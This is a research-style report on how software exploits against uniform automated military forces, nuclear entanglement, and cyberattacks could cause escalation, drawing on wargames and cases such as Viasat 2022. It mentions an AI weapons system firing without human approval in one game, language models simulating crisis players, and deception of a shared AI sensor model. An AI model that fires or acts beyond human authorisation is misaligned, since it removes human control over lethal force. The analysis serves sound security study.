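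The regime then stands to lose much more than a strait. Suppose its loss if the rival strikes first rises from 40 to 100, and its loss if its machines stop during its own attack rises from 50 to 110. If it fully trusts its machines, attacking beats waiting once the chance of a rival attack exceeds 15 percent, down from 38 percent. If it thinks they have only an even chance of working, the threshold falls from 81 percent to about 63. Repair is also harder, because the regime would have to switch off its own police, whereas an ordinary owner that takes its boats offline for two days has only the rival to worry about.

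The owner also has reasons not to attack, because machines it sends across the strait cannot guard the palace, and a failed attack might encourage its opponents at home. It might respond to a warning by pulling its forces back to the capital and arresting suspected plotters, which would be bad for its citizens but might lower the risk of an international war.

Regimes can also survive more than this reasoning assumes. Bennett (2026) notes in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* that the United States hit roughly 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, while Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. The attacks killed many senior figures, but the government's structure survived. Leaders who expect to survive an attack have less reason to risk striking first. Iran's government, however, still had large numbers of armed men who did not need a working data link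 to follow orders. A regime that had replaced such men with identical machines could not count on the same resilience. The more of them it had replaced, the more an unexplained fault in the machines would frighten its leaders.

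## How could an attack on conventional forces lead to nuclear use?

An attack on conventional forces could lead to nuclear use if it damages, or seems to damage, the systems a state needs to control its nuclear weapons. Suppose the owner of the 2,000 boats also has 40 nuclear missiles on trucks, and the missile crews get their orders over the same data link as the boats. The rival wants only to cross the strait, so it uses its exploit to cut the link. The owner's leaders lose contact with the boats and the missiles in the same minute, and they cannot tell that the rival has no interest in the missiles.

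*Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?* (Acton, 2019) traces the word "entanglement" to the political scientist John Steinbruner, who used it in 2000. Steinbruner pointed out that some of Russia's early-warning radars would be close to any fighting in Central Europe, so they might be hit even in a minor conventional conflict. Acton, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses the term more broadly. He calls a command system entangled if it serves both nuclear and conventional forces, or if conventional weapons can disable it.

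### What nuclear and conventional forces share

American early-warning satellites would detect a nuclear attack, but they also alert defences against conventional ballistic missiles. In 2022 the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, proposed a network of satellites that would track missiles throughout their flight and send targeting data directly to interceptors. Such a network would give an enemy planning a conventional missile attack even more reason to blind the satellites.

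Ground-based radars also have both nuclear and conventional roles. Russia's radars warn of nuclear attack, but they also track objects in space, which could help Russia shoot at American satellites. The United States might therefore bomb them just to protect its satellites. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, expects this overlap to grow as conventional missiles gain range. When he wrote, the radar at Fylingdales in England was the only American radar built to detect ballistic missiles that was likely to be of much use against conventional ones. Longer-range conventional missiles would make the others useful in a conventional war too.

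China's nuclear and conventional forces overlap in several well-documented ways, which Talmadge (2021) described to a commission of the US Congress in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship*. The same very-low-frequency transmitters on shore send orders to China's attack submarines and to its nuclear missile submarines. The nuclear and conventional versions of the DF-21 missile are in separate brigades, but those brigades belong to the same bases. Crews can reportedly switch the longer-range DF-26 quickly between nuclear and conventional warheads, so an enemy that destroys a DF-26 launcher to protect its ships also destroys part of China's nuclear force.

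Most of this sharing seems to be done to save money rather than for strategic reasons. Governments would have to buy more satellites if each one could serve only one kind of force. The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* attributes Russia's shared bases to economic and administrative convenience. Analysts disagree about whether China mixes its nuclear and conventional missiles on purpose to discourage attacks on them.

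### How the idea developed

In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, an article on NATO's northern flank, Posen (1982) warned that a major conventional war could push leaders into decisions they neither intended nor wanted. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) extended the argument with a study of the military competition in Europe during the 1980s. On this account, ordinary land, sea and air operations that happen to threaten nuclear forces can lead to nuclear escalation, even without a mindless accident or a leader who prefers it.

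In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, Talmadge (2017) applied this reasoning to a war between the United States and China. Talmadge calls the danger "conventional counterforce", which means using conventional weapons to destroy or endanger an opponent's nuclear arsenal, intentionally or not. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would probably sink Chinese attack submarines because they threaten its ships, but those submarines also protect the ones that carry nuclear missiles. It would bomb radars and air defences to protect its aircraft, which would also open a path to nuclear forces inland. It might also disable the shore transmitters. Each step has a conventional purpose, but together they might lead Chinese leaders to conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them. Those leaders might then see a limited nuclear strike as their least bad choice.

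Talmadge's historical example is the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders dismissed Soviet nuclear threats until they learned that Soviet officials had discussed attack plans with other countries. On three occasions they believed an attack was imminent, and they suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons. China put its small nuclear force on alert, although archives later showed that the Soviet Union had never meant to carry out its threat. The episode shows how quickly leaders can go from complacency to panic, but it ended in negotiations. In 2021, Talmadge described the risk of Chinese nuclear use as growing but "still very low in absolute terms".

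*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) shifted attention to systems far from the battlefield, such as satellites and distant radars. It also considered attacks on the United States as well as attacks by it.

### Three routes to nuclear use

Acton sets out three mechanisms, and they depend on different fears.

In crisis instability, a state fears losing its nuclear weapons. Suppose American aircraft bomb Chinese air-defence radars to clear a path to some airfields. The radars also protect nuclear missiles, so Beijing moves the missiles out of their bases to keep them safe. American satellites detect the movement, and Washington mistakes it for preparation to launch. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) warns of this kind of misreading. The danger would be greater if China planned to launch as soon as it detected an attack, because it would then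 depend on its warning system to save its missiles. Acton thought in 2019 that China was considering such a policy, perhaps only for crises.

Misinterpreted warning can affect even a state that is confident its nuclear arsenal would survive an attack. Suppose Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe and American defences are stopping most of them. To weaken those defences, Russia disables the early-warning satellites that support them. The United States also relies on those satellites to detect a nuclear attack on its own territory and to help intercept a small one, so Washington might conclude that a limited nuclear strike is on its way. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning and command systems.

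The last mechanism, the damage-limitation window, arises when a state fears it will soon lose its ability to limit the damage from a nuclear war, even if it doesn't believe a nuclear attack is imminent. The United States plans to limit this damage by destroying enemy missiles before launch and intercepting the rest, and it needs good sensors to find mobile missiles. If China began disabling those sensors to win a conventional war, Washington might fear that it would be unable to find the launchers if the war later turned nuclear. The rival in the strait reasons similarly before Friday's update, because it too may lose an option by waiting.

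Acton later added a preface to stop readers from concluding that such a plan would work. He believes the United States could not take away China's or Russia's ability to retaliate, but that leaders in a large war might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how poor it is.

Nuclear use is the extreme outcome in all three cases. In the Belfer Center's *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, a summary of the article, Acton considers lesser steps more likely. The United States might threaten to use nuclear weapons, or bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia after sparing those areas earlier in the war. China or Russia might issue threats or disperse missiles. Any of these steps could provoke the other side to escalate further.

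### Why computer intrusions are harder to read than bombs

A government may not know whether a malfunction in its radar's software was caused by an attack, whereas it would know it had been attacked if the radar exploded. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes several misunderstandings that could follow from this uncertainty.

Spying can look like an attack, because a spy and a saboteur may break into the same network in the same way. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, explains that most serious cyberattacks need months or years of groundwork inside the target. Intruders map the network, look for flaws and arrange a way to get back in. A defender who discovers them often cannot tell whether they are gathering information or preparing to destroy something, and they can change their purpose without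 leaving any sign. Some evidence suggests that the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 began as spies. Defenders also search their networks harder in a crisis, so they may discover a years-old intrusion when misreading it is most dangerous.

Better analysis of the intruder's code would only partly solve this. Even if the owner's engineers prove that the program can only spy, the rival could send something worse through the same security hole. The program may also have revealed where the mobile missiles are, which would help the rival destroy them with conventional weapons.

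Malicious code written for a conventional system could also spread to a nuclear one by mistake, even where the two have no direct connection. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has aircraft, missiles or other systems that can deliver both conventional and nuclear weapons, and code could spread through any of these. It is much harder for a planner to estimate how far code might spread than how far a bomb might miss its target, because the planner needs to know the enemy's network in detail.

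The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered that somebody had broken into American military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said that officials had "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Investigators usually get better answers when they have enough time, but they may not have it in a crisis.

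Finally, a state may suspect an attack when none has happened. A skilled intruder could leave no trace, and a government might discover the damage only when it ordered a launch and nothing happened. Leaders who believe this could mistake a worn-out part for sabotage, and operators might encourage the mistake if they would otherwise be blamed for the fault. False radar warnings during the Cold War ended when no missiles arrived, but a suspicion of hidden code could persist because no similar event would disprove it.

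This fear could make nuclear forces more dangerous even in peacetime. Acton suggests that a worried state might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its weapons, in case an enemy hacked the locks to block authorised use. It might also give launch authority to the fairly large number of junior officers who could pass on an order without electronic communications.

Acton thinks a cyber "kill switch" that permanently shut down a nuclear command system is fanciful, and that the best an attacker could hope for is a "pause button". States probably have several command systems, and given time they could find ways to launch without computers. But even a pause of a few hours would terrify the state under attack.

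### A drone fleet that shares systems with nuclear forces

The sources on entanglement mostly discuss missiles, satellites, radars and submarines, so applying their arguments to a uniform automated force is an inference. Governments publish too little about nuclear command systems for outsiders to tell whether any drone fleet shares software with them. The table is based on the assumption that the rival wants only to disable the boats.

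| What the boats share with the nuclear missiles | What the rival does | What the owner may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Data link | Cuts the boats off from their orders | The rival is isolating the missile crews |
| Warning sensors | Blinds the sensors to hide its fleet | A nuclear attack is coming |
| Command software | Shuts down the boats | The missiles will not launch either |
| Nothing, but the boats guard the missiles' base | Shuts down the boats | The missiles are the next target |

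Uniformity matters most in the row about command software. If the missile crews use a different program from the boats, the owner can infer little from the boats' failure about whether the missiles will work. If they use the same one, the owner has just seen the exploit succeed on 2,000 machines and has strong reason to think it would succeed on the missiles. The rival may never have touched the missiles, and might not even know that the two forces share a program, in which case it could not take the danger into account.

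Less obviously, if the boats and the missiles share sensors, losing those sensors is weaker evidence that the rival is planning a nuclear strike. Suppose that when the rival attacks, there is a 2 percent chance that it is planning a nuclear strike, in which case it will certainly blind the owner's nuclear warning sensors first. Suppose also that if it wants only to cross the strait, and the nuclear sensors are separate, there is a 1 percent chance that it blinds them by mistake. An owner that sees its separate sensors fail should then put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 67 percent. If the sensors are shared, any attack on the boats blinds them, so the chance stays at 2 percent when they fail.

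Entanglement therefore makes the loss of nuclear warning weaker evidence of a nuclear attack, but far more common. The sensors would fail in every attack instead of in about 3 percent of them. An owner that understood this could stay fairly calm, but it would lack the sensors that could confirm there were no missiles in the air. Leaders who had never thought about the overlap might react as though the sensors were separate from the conventional forces. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov argue in *Entanglement* that politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger because they assume that any escalation would be deliberate.

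Drones could also create a damage-limitation window. Suppose both states have nuclear weapons, and the owner uses some of its uncrewed boats to follow the rival's missile submarines. If the boats stop, the owner loses track of the submarines and may never find them again. It might be tempted to attack the submarines in the last few minutes while it still knew roughly where they were. The rival might not be able to tell whether the boats were hunting its attack submarines or its missile submarines. Acton and colleagues make this point about American uncrewed underwater vehicles, and add that commanders may use them more aggressively because no crew is at risk.

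The network's layout would also affect the result. Schneider's analysis of network types links entangled hubs to inadvertent nuclear use, and a single command hub for boats and missiles would be a clear example of such a hub.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

Militaries have been more cautious about AI in nuclear command than elsewhere. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called himself a strong supporter of military AI but said nuclear command and control was the one area "where I pause". Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, recounts these remarks and warns that automated systems for battlefield decisions might make choices that belong to people and so cause accidental or inadvertent escalation.

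In 2026, Horowitz published an article on faster wars and Schneider published one on data that operators distrust. Both discuss dangers that could arise even if no computer had authority to launch anything.

AI could also entangle forces that have separate sensors and links. If the owner uses the same learned model to interpret radar images for its boats and its nuclear warning centre, a trick that hides ships from the boats might also hide missiles from the centre or cause false warnings of missiles. This too is an inference. A ban on letting AI launch weapons would not remove this risk, because the officers deciding whether to launch would still rely on the model's output.

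By late 2026, AI had sped up the discovery of software flaws. As a result, states will probably break into more networks and find more intruders in their own, so during a crisis a government could more often be alarmed to find an intruder without knowing whether it was there to spy or to attack. AI tools that analyse malicious code quickly could help the government work out the code's purpose sooner, but they would help less in working out what the intruder planned to do next.

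### Why some analysts doubt the danger

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (Atlantic Council, 2021), Kroenig and Massa argue that the literature greatly exaggerates the risk of an attack on conventional forces leading to nuclear use. A leader who fears losing nuclear weapons can surrender, negotiate, keep fighting with conventional forces or hide the missiles. These options are usually better than a nuclear attack on an opponent that can retaliate. Even a limited strike makes little sense, they argue, because it frightens an opponent mainly by threatening more strikes, and a state about to lose its weapons cannot credibly make that threat.

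This is a strong argument against expecting leaders to start a nuclear war because a radar was damaged. It is weaker against Acton's view that threats and dispersals are more likely than immediate nuclear use. Kroenig and Massa also accept that a state might put its forces on alert or delegate launch authority to protect them, and that this could plausibly make an accident more likely.

Kroenig and Massa also raised the practical objection that a state would have little time to launch a nuclear response. A bomber flying at 1,000 km/h and detected 100 km away would arrive in about six minutes. In that time, the target state would have to identify the bomber, inform its leaders, decide on a nuclear attack and carry it out. If the bomber then dropped conventional bombs or none, the reason for a nuclear response would be gone. This objection is strong for bombers but weak for the loss of a satellite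 or data link, which could leave leaders without information for hours. Kroenig and Massa added that automation or predelegation might make such a fast launch possible, but that no nuclear state had such a plan. North Korea passed its law on automatic nuclear strikes the following year.

The limited historical record supports Kroenig and Massa. During the Korean War, American B-29 bombers, a type that could carry nuclear weapons, fought Soviet pilots who were flying in secret. India used its nuclear-capable Mirage 2000 aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999. In 1991 the United States and its allies wrecked Iraq's command network, and Saddam Hussein still did not use chemical weapons. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the other two cases involved aircraft rather than attacks on nuclear command. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that no large war between nuclear powers has tested the theory.

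Evidence from China is mixed. For *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Cunningham and Fravel studied Chinese-language sources and interviewed Chinese strategists. The strategists doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, which should make Chinese leaders reluctant to try even a limited nuclear strike. But they were also confident that a conventional war could stay conventional, while American decision-makers are more inclined to think they could control a limited nuclear war. Cunningham and Fravel conclude that these opposing beliefs increase the risk of escalation, because China may take risks in a conventional war that it would avoid if it expected the war to turn nuclear.

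Research on cyber operations is fairly reassuring too. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* concludes from decades of studies that cyber conflict does not typically escalate. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports similar findings but warns against relying on them in a crisis between great powers. When it appeared in 2020, the United States and China had not had a military crisis since they developed offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s. It concludes only that the risk "cannot be dismissed".

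Entanglement might even prevent attacks. Kroenig and Massa point out that a state with many missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads is harder to disarm, because an enemy has more targets to hit. An enemy that takes the theory seriously may also avoid attacking shared systems. In the earlier calculation, the rival's strike on the uniform force was worth 2 on average. If the strike also carried a 1 percent chance of a nuclear reply worth −1,000 to the rival, it would be worth about −8, and the rival would do better to wait.

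To benefit from this effect, the owner would have to convince the rival that its boats and missiles share a link. States usually keep such details secret, but an owner that said nothing would risk escalation without deterring anyone. Disclosing the link would also show the rival where to look for a way into the nuclear command system. Even then, the rival might not believe that the owner would start a nuclear war over idle boats. Kroenig and Massa themselves doubt that states can make such threats credible.

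## What do players do when given such a flaw in a wargame?

In the wargame that Schneider and colleagues ran with 580 players, most teams that held an exploit used it once the crisis became severe. Teams that knew only of a flaw on their own side mostly became more cautious, though some handed nuclear decisions to junior commanders or machines. The game is probably the closest available evidence on how people might behave in the strait. But its exploit blocked nuclear launches and did not involve drones, so applying the results to a uniform automated force is an inference.

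### A crisis between two equal states

The Naval War College and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran the game from 2017 to 2020, according to Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, an archive record. The game had 115 teams of about four to six people. Each team played the cabinet of an imaginary country, Our State, and its members chose roles such as head of state or defence minister. The neighbouring country, Other State, had conventional and nuclear forces equal to Our State's.

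In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, and announces that it now rules the region. It threatens to protect its gain by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

The designers randomly gave each team an exploit against Other State's nuclear command, a vulnerability in the team's own, both, or neither. They described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly the same words, as a likely way to temporarily block one side's nuclear launches. Vulnerable teams also read that it was unclear how to fix the flaw. Each team then wrote a plan from sixteen listed actions, and each player answered a survey about the reasons for the plan.

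### Results by condition

In the first scenario, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, and none used nuclear weapons. In the second, 85 percent of teams launched air attacks and 78 percent attacked at sea, but only 37 percent launched a counter-invasion and 9 percent used nuclear weapons. Results differed across the four conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Used the exploit, scenario 1 | Used the exploit, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
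|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half the exploit-only rate | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |

In the second scenario, almost 90 percent of the teams with an exploit also put their nuclear forces on alert. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

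The exploit probably did make nuclear use more likely in the second scenario. Each condition had only about 25 teams, and roughly five teams with only the exploit and three with both used nuclear weapons. If exploits made no difference, there would be less than a 1 percent chance that all eight of these teams had one. But chance could easily explain the gap between 21 and 11 percent. It could also explain the difference in nuclear alerts in the first scenario, since a gap that large would appear about one time in five even if the exploit had no effect.

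### Confidence in the exploit

Schneider and colleagues conclude that confidence in an exploit led to the riskiest behaviour, while fear of a vulnerability did not lead any team to use nuclear weapons early. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider recalled being surprised by this, having expected uncertainty to be the main path to war. In the games, uncertainty made players anxious and slowed them down.

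Exploits also encouraged teams to plan larger attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote explicitly about counterforce attacks on Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use the exploit for this, nineteen planned to combine it with other kinds of attack, and only four planned to attack without it. One exploit-only team intended to disable Other State's nuclear command, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and force a surrender. Because the exploit's effect was temporary, the team had a reason to do permanent damage quickly, as the commitment problem would suggest.

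Many players nevertheless expected the exploit to be less escalatory than a visible attack because Other State might not be able to trace it. A few teams instead used it openly as a signal. One planned to attack the nuclear command, admit it, and give Other State three hours to withdraw or face a nuclear attack.

A little over 30 percent of the teams that had no exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario. Nothing in their materials described such a weapon, yet some made it the centre of their strategy. This is perhaps the study's best evidence of overconfidence, because these players must have had faith in cyberattacks before the game began.

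The high rate of use among teams that did have an exploit is weaker evidence of overconfidence. Their handouts said it would probably work, and players normally trust their handouts. A real leader would hear the same estimate from engineers who might be wrong or eager to please. In the strait, a drop in the rival's confidence from 80 to 70 percent was enough to make the attack not worth launching. The game left out most of the doubt that could cause such a drop.

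Schneider and colleagues reply that players reacted differently to the same wording when it described a vulnerability. For example, many vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw although their handout gave them no way to do so, which suggests wishful thinking. But other vulnerable teams held back because they believed Other State's exploit would work, so they trusted it about as much as its owners would have.

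### Teams that knew they were vulnerable

Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second thought it made their team more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some said this was because their weapons might not launch. One player reported "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". No team cited fear of the vulnerability in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

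The earlier calculation for the owner in the strait gave the same result when the exploit was already in the boats, and the players seem to have reached it without calculating. But their handout described an exploit that Other State could already use, so the game did not test one that would work only later, which is the case where an owner has most reason to attack early.

Some vulnerable teams tried to ensure they could still retaliate. One wanted to move its nuclear command to "an autonomous level", and another planned to emphasise "dead hand" orders, similar to the Soviet Perimeter system. In the first scenario, before any invasion of the rest of the country, a team with both an exploit and a vulnerability let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. This meant that a cyberattack that killed nobody could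 have started a nuclear war. The team planned to tell Other State about the order.

Schneider and colleagues write that many teams chose predelegation or automation, but they do not give a number. The quotations show only that some players found these options attractive. It is also unclear how many of these teams would have kept to their plan after an adviser had explained the risk of an accident.

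Fear did influence some teams that had both an exploit and a vulnerability. In the first scenario, teams with both used their exploit about half as often as exploit-only teams, and 23 percent said that their own vulnerability had restrained their use of cyberattacks. In the second, 92 percent used their exploit. One team assumed that Other State had already compromised its nuclear command, and attacked Other State's command to buy time. Fear gave some of these teams a reason to use their exploit, but it did not make them fire nuclear weapons. If both navies in the strait had uniform fleets and each had an exploit against the other's, mutual vulnerability might restrain them early in a dispute, but not once either expected an attack.

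### A tempted rival and a frightened owner

The results strengthen the case for worrying that a rival would be tempted to strike first. Two of the six claims were that a rival would trust its exploit and would rather strike than wait. Most players who had an exploit did both once the crisis was severe. Even nuclear and cyber specialists used it, although an attack on nuclear command is about the most dangerous kind of cyberattack.

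But the players were defending themselves. Other State had already taken territory in the first scenario and had invaded in the second. Few teams tried to take Other State's territory, and most wanted to return to the situation before the crisis. The game therefore cannot show whether a state at peace would start a war because it had found a good exploit. The results fit better with the earlier argument that an exploit becomes tempting once a government thinks it will have to fight anyway.

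More than half of the exploit-only teams also held back in the first scenario, and many players said they were saving the exploit for later, although their handout warned that nobody knew how long the access would last. A vague risk of losing the exploit was apparently not enough to make most teams hurry. The game did not test a firmer deadline like the one Friday's update sets for the rival in the strait.

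The players did not try to use their nuclear weapons before losing them, which in one respect weakens the case for worrying about a frightened owner. In the later article on networks, Schneider adds that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when a cyber vulnerability could be the cause. But the plans for automation and predelegation support the claim that an owner may respond to a flaw by reducing human control. This would be easier with drones, because the owner of 2,000 armed boats may only need to change a setting.

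### How much weight the results can bear

No opponent answered the teams' moves. Each team wrote a plan for the first scenario, and the second scenario followed regardless of what the team had done. No team that used its exploit was told that the exploit had failed or that Other State had retaliated. *Wargames as Data* (2023) argues that such one-sided play mutes the consequences of players' actions and may make players less engaged. The design lets researchers compare many teams in exactly the same situation, but it measures how willing people are to begin an attack, not how the attack would end.

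Schneider and colleagues defend the format by noting that players often wrote conditional plans for what Other State might do next. Players who saved their exploit were also clearly thinking beyond a single move. Team discussion may have restrained players too. One player, acting as head of state, pushed for nuclear use and reported being "overruled and impeached". A real leader with sole authority over nuclear weapons would be harder to overrule.

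About 71 percent of the players were American. Fifteen percent described themselves as cyber experts and 16 percent as nuclear experts, and 18 percent were students or early in their careers. Inexperience does not seem to explain the results, because teams with a nuclear expert were not noticeably more restrained. In the second scenario, 12 percent of those teams used nuclear weapons, compared with 9 percent of all teams. The numbers are too small to show that teams with experts were more aggressive.

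The players' exploit also differed from one against conventional robots because it blocked nuclear retaliation, the worst possible reply. An exploit that stops 2,000 boats would not disable the owner's missiles. The rival in the strait would therefore gain less from its exploit than the players did, though it might also expect a milder response. Schneider argues in a later article that a flaw affecting a whole type of nuclear platform, for example in the software that navigates ships or controls missile silos, would also tempt an attacker to strike first. That case is somewhat closer to a flaw in a fleet of boats, but Schneider bases the argument on theory and earlier games and has not tested it with players.

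The game, which ended in 2020, also predates AI that can find software flaws in large numbers. Players today might trust an exploit even more, or they might expect the other side to have already found and fixed the flaw.

### Does anyone retaliate for a lost drone?

A rival will find an attack on uncrewed machines more attractive if it expects little retaliation. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this by giving 28 people with military experience, in seven teams, 30 minutes to write a plan for responding to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft. In the scenario, the fictional country Katunia shoots the aircraft down over an American ally's territory. Four teams read that it was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

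All three teams that lost a crew proposed a military strike, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If the crew had made no difference, the chance of this split would have been 1 in 35. Two of the teams that lost a crew also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

The discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about it. One asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", and that player's team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator". An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Even so, both groups talked mostly about practical matters such as preventing further attacks and protecting America's reputation.

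The teams that lost drones still responded to the attack. One planned to send fighter jets with future drones and threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. Others proposed a show of force or a diplomatic protest. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. They did so even when they read that the pilot had been rescued, so deaths do not fully explain the difference.

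These results suggest that the rival could try its exploit on one or two boats without provoking much of a response. They also make it more plausible that a failed attack would do the rival little harm, so it could strike with less confidence of success. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more likely to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation.

Lin-Greenberg warns that repeated attacks on drones could bring a harsher response, particularly if the losses seriously weaken a state's ability to operate, and that states with small fleets may reach this point sooner. A disarming strike that switched off 2,000 armed boats would cause that kind of loss all at once. The owner would be reacting to an invasion fleet heading for its shore, and would probably care very little that nobody had died on the boats.

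According to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, drones may still make leaders readier to use force because their own personnel are not at risk. Lin-Greenberg expects this to make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. In the strait, a minor clash could grow into the kind of crisis in which Schneider's players used their exploits.

### A game with a misfiring automated weapon

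A later game involved a system closer to automated forces. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played advisers to the American president during a crisis near Taiwan. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats crowd an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The Navy has a new AI system that connects all the ships' defences, chooses targets and can fire without human approval.

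Some teams read that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time, and others read 95 to 99 percent. The designers also varied how well the crew had trained with it. Each team recommended whether the AI should fire by itself, choose targets for a person to approve, or stay out of the decision. Whatever the team recommended, in the next move a destroyer in the AI system fired on the militia boats and killed many of the people aboard.

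Neither the accuracy nor the training had a measurable effect on the human teams' choices, but the teams did respond to whether China seemed to want a wider conflict. With only 48 teams, the game could have missed a modest effect of accuracy, but people should worry much more about a system that misjudges up to three threats in ten than about one that misjudges at most one in twenty. If governments pay as little attention to such figures, an owner might leave its boats on automatic fire after learning of a flaw, and a rival might not distinguish carefully between good and mediocre exploits. Both points are inferences, because nobody hacked the AI in this game.

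Lamparth and colleagues also had language models play the game, which could in principle solve the problem of small samples. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now well out of date. The models made many of the same choices as the human teams, but the simulated players rarely argued with each other. Describing all the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they did.

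*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of newer models in simulated nuclear crises, argues that models can play thousands of games and help researchers find where the models' reasoning resembles that of people. But the results may depend heavily on the set-up. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states in which AI players avoided war over several turns, although League and Dawson had expected escalation based on earlier studies. Games between models can suggest which situations to test, but finding out how frightened or confident people will become requires human players.

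None of these games gave players an exploit against a fleet of identical drones. Designers of a useful game would tell some teams that the exploit had a 60 percent chance of working and others 90 percent, and would give some teams an exploit that expired on a fixed date. The game would also need a live opponent who could repair the flaw, retaliate or attack first. Schneider and colleagues call for tests of how changes to the exploit affect players' willingness to use it.

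## Have states opened wars by disabling an opponent's systems through software?

States have begun major attacks this way at least twice. Russian hackers cut off a satellite internet network an hour before Russian troops entered Ukraine in February 2022, and American cyber forces moved first against Iran in February 2026. Both seem to have helped the attacker briefly, but neither disarmed the defender. The table also includes smaller operations, a sabotage campaign and an accident. None of these cases involved a uniform automated force, so applying them to the boats in the strait is an inference.

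| Case | What failed | For how long | What it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2007 (reported) | Air defences, number unknown | Hours at most | May have helped one air raid |
| US missiles, 2010 (a fault) | Contact with 50 missiles | Under an hour | Nothing |
| Viasat, 2022 | 40,000 to 45,000 modems | Hours to weeks, some for good | Disputed |
| Hezbollah, 2024 | Thousands of pagers | For good | Weakened Hezbollah before an offensive |
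| Iran, June 2025 | Air defences, number unknown | Not disclosed | Helped one air raid |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | Power, radar and radios | Not disclosed | Helped one commando raid |
| Iran, February 2026 | Communications and sensors, number unknown | Probably a few hours | Helped achieve surprise |

### The modems that failed as Russia invaded

The American company Viasat provides satellite internet through its KA-SAT network, which has more than 100,000 customers in Europe and the Middle East. Ukraine's army and police were among them. On 24 February 2022, hackers from Russian military intelligence sent commands that stopped a large number of home modems from connecting. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over about 45 minutes. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* gives the total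 as 40,000 to 45,000.

All of these modems were in one section of the network, which a contractor ran for household customers. Viasat managed its government and mobile customers separately, and they kept their service although they used the same satellite. Splitting the boats into groups with unrelated software might limit the damage from an attack in a similar way.

Viasat had largely stabilised the network within hours, but repairing the modems took much longer. A factory reset could restore them, and some recovered after an over-the-air update. Others were reportedly still offline more than two weeks later, and thousands never worked again. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The attackers also flooded the network with traffic to keep customers from reconnecting, and when Viasat countered this, the attackers targeted particular terminals. An owner trying to restart 2,000 boats could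 face the same kind of interference.

In 2022 Viasat said it had no evidence that the attackers had used its normal process for updating modems. But Mark Colaluca, its security chief, said the following year that they had reached a server that delivered software updates. If so, the attack shows that an owner's update channel can spread damage through its equipment.

The attack also cut the remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which went on generating power automatically. A boat that can finish its task alone might also keep working after losing its connection.

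Analysts disagree about whether the attack helped Russia on the battlefield. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, Bateman (2022) reports that the Ukrainian official Victor Zhora first described "a really huge loss in communications" but later said that the army had used Viasat only as a backup to its landlines. Ukrainian commanders near Kyiv lost contact with front-line soldiers, but they blamed jamming. Bateman thinks the loss of the modems could plausibly have made the problem worse. Russia still failed to take Kyiv, but an attack can help in the first few days even if the campaign fails.

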